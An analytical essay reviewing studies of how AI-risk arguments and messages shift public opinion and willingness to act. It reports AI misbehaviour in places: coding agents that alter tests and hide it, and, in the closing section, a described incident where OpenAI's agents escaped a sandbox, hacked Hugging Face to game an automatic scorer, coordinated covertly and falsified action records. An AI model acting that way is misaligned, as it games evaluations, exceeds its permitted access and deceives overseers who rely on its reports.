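The table groups the eleven texts by how much they raised people's estimates. Expert opinion came last, but the other texts are not ranked within their groups.

| Effect on estimates | Text | What it argues |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Human non-alignment | People given much more power may choose futures that others find catastrophic |
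| Highest | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them |
| Highest | Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
| Middle | Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | People will build highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human welfare |
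| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | AI will make better decisions than people, who will hand most decisions over to it |
| Lowest | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how trained AI works, so it may have catastrophic side effects |
| Lowest | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can leave everyone worse off |
| Lowest | Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks |
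| Lowest | Music production (the dummy) | AI may contribute a lot to making music |
| Lowest | Expert opinion | Experts think there is a substantial chance of catastrophe |

None of these texts states the orthogonality thesis. "Competent non-aligned agents" comes closest, because it describes AI that is very good at pursuing goals that are bad for people. The illustrated version on AI Impacts' website gives the helpful example of computer-controlled opponents in video games, which can be highly skilled and still have goals opposed to the player's. But the text asserts without argument that people won't work out how to give AI good goals, and it doesn't address the belief that a smart enough machine would become good.

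"Powerful black boxes" resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about training. The text describes how developers produce AI by repeatedly adjusting a random system until it behaves as they want, without understanding the resulting mechanism. It was among the least effective texts, but it omits the main point of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which is how such a system could come to have goals of its own.

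"Human non-alignment" applies something like the orthogonality thesis to people. In the illustrated version, a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian agree about policy today. With unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the world with pleasure machines, the deep ecologist might return it to nature and the Christian might build magnificent churches. This text was among the most effective, which fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more Americans feared people using AI than feared AI agents.

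None of the survey's texts includes the claim that AI will build better AI, so the survey doesn't measure how people respond to it. "Loss of control via speed" comes closest, since self-improvement is one reason to expect very rapid change, but the text doesn't include that reason. In "catastrophic tools", AI speeds up research on other technologies, not on AI.

"Catastrophic tools" and "loss of control via speed" both did better than "competent non-aligned agents", which supporters of capability-first outreach could cite as evidence. But "large impacts", which relies almost entirely on the scale of what AI will do, was among the least effective texts. "Catastrophic tools" is also partly about giving dangerous technology to more people, so its success may have come from fear of misuse.

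### How far apart two arguments would have to be

These comparisons hold only if the ranking is reliable. With five hundred people divided among eleven texts, each text had only about 45 readers, so an argument's rank depends heavily on who happened to read it.

The overall results allow a rough estimate of how much people's changes varied. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. If they all moved by the same number of points, *m*, the average change is 0.20*m* − 0.15*m*, or 0.05*m*. The average change was 1.3 points, so *m* is 26. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the changes were spread, is then √(0.35 × 26² − 1.3²), or about 15 points.

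That figure is an assumption. Half of the participants started at 11 per cent or lower, so they could not have fallen by 26 points. The decreases were therefore probably smaller than the increases, which would make the true spread narrower. But some people will have moved much further than others, which would make it wider.

With a standard deviation of 15 points, the average changes for two texts would have to differ by about 6.2 points (1.96 × 15 × √(2/45)) to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That is almost five times the average effect of all the real arguments.

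The 6.2-point threshold applies only if a researcher chose the two texts before seeing the results. Eleven texts form 55 pairs, and some pairs will be far apart by luck. A standard correction, which divides the permitted error rate by 55, raises the threshold to about 10.5 points. If all eleven texts had exactly the same effect, luck alone would put the best and worst about 7 points apart on average.

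| Assumed spread of changes | Difference needed between two texts chosen in advance | Difference needed between any two of the eleven | Average gap between best and worst if all are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4.1 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| 15 points | 6.2 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| 20 points | 8.3 | 14.0 | 9.5 |

Counting how many people moved upward gives a similar answer without any assumption about the spread. An average text moved about nine of its 45 readers upward, and another text would have to move about 18 to be reliably better.

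Even the evidence that reading an argument raises people's estimates is weak. In the main round, about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7 per cent of the time. The dummy text's place in the bottom three is also weak evidence, because it would have landed there 27 per cent of the time if none of the texts had any effect.

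Some evidence suggests that the order wasn't entirely random. AI Impacts names four texts that Grace and Young considered the worst: black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and music. All four finished in the bottom five, which would happen only 1.5 per cent of the time if the order were random. This evidence would be stronger if they had published their judgement before seeing the results. At most it suggests that these four arguments were weaker than the rest. It doesn't help decide between "competent non-aligned agents" and "loss of control via speed", the two texts that matter most to the dispute over where to begin.

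A survey would have to be much larger to settle such questions. Assuming the same spread, researchers would need about 880 readers per text to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point difference between two texts, or about 9,700 readers for all eleven texts.

### Headlines with a control group

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three experiments that used headlines instead of arguments. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, warning that AI might cause a catastrophe. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the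 style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

People who saw the warnings of catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up a point. But when people in the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

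These experiments are better evidence than the survey by Grace and Young that a warning can change what people believe, because random assignment and a control group make it hard to explain the difference in any other way. But they give little evidence of why people changed their minds. A headline can make a danger seem more real just by showing that newspapers take it seriously, and Hoes and Gilardi did not compare headlines about AI's goals with headlines about its power.

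### A book talk at Harvard

A lecture audience gets far more explanation than someone reading a headline or a few numbered premises. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes how an audience's views changed at an event at the Harvard Science Center on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who works on science education, and answered audience questions for another 13.

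According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), Soares opened with a hypothetical rather than with the orthogonality thesis or self-improvement. In it, mad scientists breed very intelligent "razor crabs" and plan to put them in control of factories and weapons. He said people might laugh at first, but they should certainly be concerned before the crabs started winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then showed news articles about AI models winning gold medals there.

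This opening uses the medals to show how capable AI has become. It also begins an argument about goals, using breeding to illustrate Soares's view that developers grow AI without knowing what is going on inside it.

The Tech reports that Soares then argued that training gives AI drives that only approximate what its developers want. His human example was birth control. His machine example was coding agents, which sometimes change the tests when a programmer asks them to fix a program that is failing them. When told not to, an agent apologises, then sometimes does it again and hides it better. Soares later warned that an AI could build better and better versions of its own code, much as humans went from stone hammers to factories. He finished by calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

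About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent.

A third of the 89 respondents chose a higher range after the event, 7 per cent chose a lower one and 61 per cent did not change. The median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because a median measured in ranges can only move in large jumps.

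The share of people who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. People also became slightly more confident in their probability estimates, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

The people who knew least about the subject changed most. The table leaves out the one participant who had never heard of the arguments.

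| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

All these groups had started with similar estimates. The fall among experts comes from just two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have given more weight to objections Kestin raised, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

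Most of the Harvard audience did not change their estimates, but those who did mostly became more worried, despite hearing objections. In Grace and Young's first round, where people saw counterarguments, those who changed mostly became less worried. Soares was at Harvard to answer the objections. Perhaps replying to an objection removes much of its effect, but the two audiences differed in so many ways that this is only a guess.

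The Harvard audience was also far from typical. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised the event with the book's full subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, so people who found that claim ridiculous could choose not to attend. Before Soares spoke, the typical participant put the risk at about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Ninety-three per cent already considered AI risk a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in 2023 and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Only four of the 89 participants were undergraduates. Half of the people in the hall did not complete both surveys, and those who stayed to answer the second may have liked the talk more than those who left.

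The survey had no control group either. Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 29 raised them, which is very unlikely to be chance, but that doesn't show that the arguments were the cause. The audience knew what answers Soares hoped for, and anonymity reduces the pressure to give them but doesn't remove it. Thinking about extinction for an hour might also make it seem more likely, whatever the speaker says. The organisers of a talk with more applicants than seats could assign places by lottery, question both those who got in and those who didn't, and question everyone again a month later to see whether any effect had lasted.

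The larger change among newcomers is consistent with the arguments persuading people who had not heard them before. But newcomers may also have weaker opinions and be more inclined to agree with a confident speaker. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just learned a lot may have underestimated how much they knew before it.

Even if the talk changed minds, it can't show which part did so, because the audience heard about capability, goals and self-improvement within an hour. It also can't show whether people came to support what Soares was asking for, since someone can call AI risk a global priority and still want companies to keep building more powerful systems under stricter rules.

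### AI experts who had not met the arguments

The ten self-described experts at Harvard were too few to show how specialists react. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Most were academics, and about 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. Roughly one in ten of those he emailed took part, so people with strong views about AI risk may be overrepresented.

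Many of these experts did not know the standard terms of the debate. Only 21 per cent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Field's abstract describes the 21 per cent as those who "had heard of" it, which understates how many recognised the term.

People could accept the idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. A speaker making this point may therefore not need to teach the term first, even to specialists.

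Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety research, since people who knew its terms were more worried on average. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 per cent thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

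Field also ran a small experiment that bears more directly on where to begin. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts:

- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the difficulty of aligning AI
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, mostly about other inventions
- a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention existential risk

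Russell's text is close to goals-first outreach, and Aschenbrenner's is closer to capability-first. Participants found Russell's the most plausible and convincing, but no text changed their beliefs significantly more than any other. Some readers objected to extrapolation, and one compared it to assuming that transistors will keep shrinking until they are impossibly small. This objection is to forecasts of AI's power, and an audience of engineers may be quicker to raise it than the general public.

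The texts may have differed in effectiveness even though the difference was not significant. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal. Answers about whether people overstate the risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 on a five-point scale, so a comparison of final answers alone would have needed a difference of about 0.7 points to be significant. That is a lot to expect from an excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make the test more sensitive, but with so few readers it could still easily miss a modest effect.

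### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the worried

A long and careful exchange might change minds more than a short text does. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, organised one in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this exchange between 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

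The sceptical and worried participants read background material, debated online and met members of the other group by video every two weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

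Persuasion explained little of even this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The groups also agreed that AI would probably become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about when AI would far surpass people in everything that matters, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone,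 and how well society would respond.

Telling an audience like this only that AI will one day be very powerful would achieve nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities would also do little to settle the disagreement. The orthogonality thesis would probably not persuade the sceptics either, since they generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

The sceptics said a real demonstration of danger would shift their views. One of the best questions the groups found was whether independent testers would discover, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive answer would raise the sceptics' estimates, and a negative one would reassure the worried group. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried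 participant.

The two groups disagreed less about how to respond to the risk than about how large it is. Several sceptics thought even their own low estimates were worryingly high. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity, because both were far too high.

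## Message tests that compare extinction with jobs and children

People who think an AI catastrophe is likely may still not sign petitions or write to their representatives, as campaigns need them to. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

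The paper therefore recommends a third way to begin outreach, with claims about the harm AI does now rather than about what it can do. The Centre for Future Generations' online summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*, lists the centre's co-authors as the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, and the campaign agency Blue State.

### A forced choice among 18 messages

The test covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each theme had three messages of similar length that used different tactics, such as stating a risk or telling a story. People answered online on 20 and 21 October 2025, and the researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

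Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), prevents people from giving every message a high rating.

A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 1,000 times and was picked as best 400 times and as worst 150 times would score 0.25. In the paper's scores too, zero means that people picked a message as best and worst about equally often.

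Each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times. In AI Impacts' survey, each text had about 45 readers. Chance differences in who read which message therefore explain much less of the ranking in this test, even though each person made many choices.

But MaxDiff compares messages only with each other. Suppose 60 per cent of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 55 per cent after reading about extinction. MaxDiff could give the same order if the figures were 6 per cent and 1 per cent, although the extinction message would be worth using in the first case and nearly useless in the second.

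### What came first and last

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that the rising cost of living made losing a job feel like an immediate concern. The three messages about children also scored well, and their scores were the most consistent of any theme. In focus groups, people repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots.

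In the paper's detailed results, existential risk came last or second-last in most groups and fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

The ranking also mixes everyday harms with catastrophes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did badly. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security helped the weapons messages, which appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People may also fear an armed person more readily than a machine pursuing a goal, which would fit the Quinnipiac result on misuse.

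A bigger uncertainty is whether three messages can represent a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled its theme's average below zero. Without it, the average was zero. Different extinction messages could also have changed the extinction theme's score, though perhaps not its rank.

### A British trial and a small march

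A British trial had a similar result for extinction but a different one for jobs. The research group Social Change Lab ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, describes the results. On an index of willingness to act, messages about environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The American test had no messages about the environment.

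Jobs may have scored lower in Britain because people don't see losing one as a political matter. The American focus groups are weak evidence for this. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own risk with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

According to *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab planned to measure actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions. More than a quarter of participants signed a petition for AI regulation. The post gives this figure only for the whole sample, so it doesn't show whether reading about extinction made people less likely to sign.

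The post also compares attendance at a protest with signatures on a petition. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But marching takes more effort than signing, and not all the marchers came because of extinction. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that PauseAI held the march with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on existing harms, and that the two groups turned out in equal numbers. A disappointing turnout would therefore count against both messages.

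### Three suggested causes

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why existential risk fails to move people. The message test did not examine any of them, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. It draws on terror management theory, which says that people defend themselves psychologically against reminders that they will die. This can hardly be the full explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and they did better.

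The second possible cause is that people have a poor intuition for exponential growth. Suppose an AI's ability doubled every four months. It would be 8 times as great after one year and 512 times as great after three. Someone who expected the first year's gain to repeat each year would predict that it would be only 22 times as great after three years. If this cause matters, it particularly affects speakers who open with self-improvement, because they ask listeners to imagine progress that speeds up further progress. But a message about extinction need not mention growth, and listeners can fear a catastrophe without working out how fast AI is improving.

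The third is that people can't connect extinction with their own lives. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and few people have any experience that resembles an AI catastrophe. Yet people can worry about AI without feeling personally at risk. *What concerns people about AI?*, a report by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found that 43 per cent of 403 Americans were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4 per cent were more concerned about their own lives. A personal connection might still affect whether people act, which the survey did not measure.

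*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* attributes a different third cause to the paper, which is that motivating stories need a victim to rescue, and extinction leaves no survivors. This explanation is also untested, but it suggests a different remedy, in which a speaker could describe a particular community in danger, even one the listener does not belong to.

### From everyday worries to rules on catastrophic risk

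Trippenbach and colleagues also want to prevent catastrophes, and they think campaigns about everyday harms can help. They expect people who worry about jobs or children to put pressure on politicians, who will respond with new rules. Some of those rules would require institutions and methods that governments could later apply to catastrophic risks.

The paper gives the example of suicides connected with chatbots. To prevent more of them, a government might require companies to test AI systems before release, submit to independent audits, publish information about their products and protect whistleblowers. It might also make companies liable for harm. All of these measures could also be useful against more dangerous systems. The paper compares this to environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a lasting political agenda.

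Public pressure may produce rules that don't address catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could end with age limits on chatbots or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving regulators wider powers. Opponents could also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

Even a law that requires safety testing might cover the wrong thing. A test of whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves would not reveal whether it would deceive engineers who wanted to shut it down. Rules that apply only to released products would not cover a system that a company uses internally. People who fear for their jobs may ask for retraining or compensation, and people who oppose a local data centre may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere.

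The paper's answer is that campaigners have to make the connection deliberately, by presenting each harm as evidence that governments need to oversee AI more broadly. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a similar message structure, moving from current problems to emerging and then future ones.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The law that followed gave platforms wide duties over content and age checks. Ministers have since added offences to it, and the government extended it to AI chatbots after people used xAI's Grok to make intimate deepfakes.

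This shows that concern about children can lead to a broad law that survives opposition and is later extended. But the extensions the post describes concern content and services that hurt users or other individuals, and none deals with an AI system that escapes its makers' control. The post calls the overlap between such rules and the rules needed for the most advanced AI its least proven claim.

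A closer example is California, whose legislature in 2025 passed a law on companion chatbots and another requiring developers of the most advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The post doesn't show that the first law helped the second pass, and the second may instead show that legislators will address catastrophic risk directly. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used arguments about catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Opening with extinction may therefore work well in a meeting with a legislator even if it works poorly in a petition.

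These cases also count against the paper's claim that public mobilisation over everyday harms is necessary, though mobilisation may still make laws stronger or harder to repeal.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Critics of existential risk campaigns worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

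Hoes and Gilardi designed their three headline experiments to test whether catastrophe headlines distract people from AI's immediate harms. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If the catastrophe headlines were distracting, people who saw them should have given lower ratings than the control group.

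| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Difference from the control group | *p*-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 scale | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
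| Impact, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-values are corrected because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. After the correction, the only significant result in the table is an increase.

The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the best evidence of distraction. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. That experiment's uncorrected *p*-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about ±0.3 points, so a fall of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Throughout the third experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

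So warning the public about extinction probably won't make people care less about biased software or lost jobs, since they can worry about both kinds of danger at once. Institutions may react differently because regulators have limited staff and newspapers have limited space on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result doesn't show how talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

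### Sixteen concerns rated one at a time

In October 2025, Travis M. asked participants to rate 16 concerns about AI separately, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"), rather than using MaxDiff. The highest average ratings went to misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, all of which involve people misusing AI. Job losses came fourth and superintelligence thirteenth. Romantic and other relationships with AI came fifteenth, ahead only of the possibility that AI suffers. The list had no separate concern about children.

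Concern about superintelligence still averaged above 2, the score for "somewhat concerned". People can rank a danger near the bottom of a list and still take it seriously, which a forced choice would not show. The exact order in the middle of the list is uncertain because many of the averages were too close to separate reliably.

People who worried more about any one of the 16 risks also tended to worry more about each of the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Like the headline experiments, this makes it unlikely that, for most people, fear of present harms reduces fear of superintelligence or vice versa.

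Half of the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer text on superintelligence contains both arguments that advocates disagree over, with capability first. It describes a scenario with a billion AI systems, each smarter than any person and able to do 1,000 hours of research in a minute. It then describes a superintelligence whose goal is to make as much money as possible, and gives an argument from instrumental convergence that this would be dangerous.

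The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. That figure combines all 16 concerns, so it doesn't show whether the text on superintelligence worked. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

More detail may not make a message more persuasive. The message about the AI therapist did poorly despite being vivid, and the Seismic test found that plain statements of risk about jobs and children did better than stories. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* argues, however, that vivid stories may raise concern, especially if they show how the danger affects individual people.

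### Fear, hope and what people will support

The tone of a message can matter even when its subject stays the same. A study of 1,200 Americans compared fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about existential risk with a control group. The fearful appeal increased perceived risk the most, while the hopeful appeal increased support for regulation the most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work.

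The fearful appeal raised concern more than the hopeful one, but the hopeful appeal did more to raise support for regulation, so the better choice depends on the campaign's goal. It also depends on the policy, since the fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Both appeals made people more likely to look for information about AI risks and discuss them.

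The study varied the tone of its messages but not the argument, so its results don't show whether outreach should begin with AI's goals or its capabilities. A speaker can sound fearful or hopeful both when saying that AI might have the wrong goals and when forecasting how powerful it will become.

### Topics of harm and the arguments behind them

The message tests have a similar limitation. They compare topics of harm, whereas the dispute over where to begin is about how to explain the danger. A speaker can explain either job losses or extinction by describing AI's abilities or its goals, as these invented examples show:

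| | Job losses | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can already do much of an accountant's work, and it keeps improving. | AI may soon be powerful enough to take control from people. |
| Goals | An AI manager that learns to cut costs may dismiss staff the owners wanted to keep. | A brilliant AI could have a goal that leaves no room for people. |

If a message about jobs does better than one about extinction, that favours talking about jobs, but it doesn't help to choose between opening with the orthogonality thesis and opening with AI capabilities. To compare those openings, researchers would have to keep the harm the same and vary the explanation.

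Willingness to act also doesn't show that people understand the danger. Someone may sign a petition about AI and jobs without having considered that an AI could pursue a goal nobody gave it.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* expresses the hope that action can lead to understanding. Parents who start paying attention because of AI companions might learn why companies can't make these systems reliably safe for children, and then see that the same problem could arise in other systems. A companion that encourages a child to self-harm, against its makers' wishes, could introduce the idea that training can produce behaviour nobody chose. But parents could just as easily conclude that the company was careless and that an age limit would solve the problem. Researchers could find out which conclusion people draw by asking those who had joined a campaign about AI companions to explain,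 in their own words, why the chatbot had behaved that way.

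## Focus groups before and after the Hugging Face incident

A campaign that begins with jobs or children still has to connect those concerns to catastrophe. Engagious, a consultancy that refines messages for businesses and advocacy groups, tested a script designed to do that. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, first on 28 and 29 July 2026 and again on 13 and 20 August. Between the two rounds, more details of a real AI incident became public, and Engagious rewrote the script to include it.

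The groups were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen. Engagious has run its dial tests online since 2020, so it can put people from different regions in the same group.

### The script and its first version

The researchers expected that they would first have to talk about AI problems people already worried about. They would then use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and ask for regulation last. The version they ended up recommending has four parts:

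1. Current problems: lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment, hacked others and deceived people.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humans on its own.
4. Government rules.

This order begins with claims about present harms, so the dial tests did not compare outreach that starts with AI's goals with outreach that starts with its capabilities. The third part discusses misuse before AI acting on its own, which suits an audience that mostly fears misuse.

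In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

General distrust of business is a poor explanation for the conservatives' reaction. According to Gallup (2026), Republicans are more likely than other political groups to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, although the share who do fell from 41 per cent in 2025 to 35 per cent in 2026. People who trust companies may doubt that a chief executive would keep building something he really thought could kill everyone, while people who suspect the companies may take his warning as an admission. Either group might also take it for marketing, as a quarter of Americans did in the Politico poll. Appeals to authority may be weak in general, since the text about expert opinion also came last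 in AI Impacts' survey.

Participants in the first round supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
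- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

A campaign for these rules may therefore not need to persuade anyone about extinction. But several of the rules would obviously appeal to people who never think about extinction, such as those that stop China from getting chips or keep a data centre out of the neighbourhood. None of the six would stop companies from building superintelligence, so the result doesn't show that people who don't fear a catastrophe would support the ban MIRI wants.

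### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, which can take actions on a computer, inside an isolated environment called a sandbox. It had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network.

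METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Because the agents could not do these tasks, they looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so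 the attack did not help them.

Early coverage made the agents sound more innocent than later research did. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents may not have thought they were cheating. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. They also found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records of agents' actions that they checked. One agent, however, called the break-in "clearly unethical" and declined to take part.

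OpenAI missed several chances to step in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

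### The second version

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the incident on 21 July, a week before the first round of focus groups. Two days after the disclosure, *AI labs have a trust problem* (Nolan, 2026) called the incident a viral news story. Yet most of the people Engagious questioned had not heard of it before their session.

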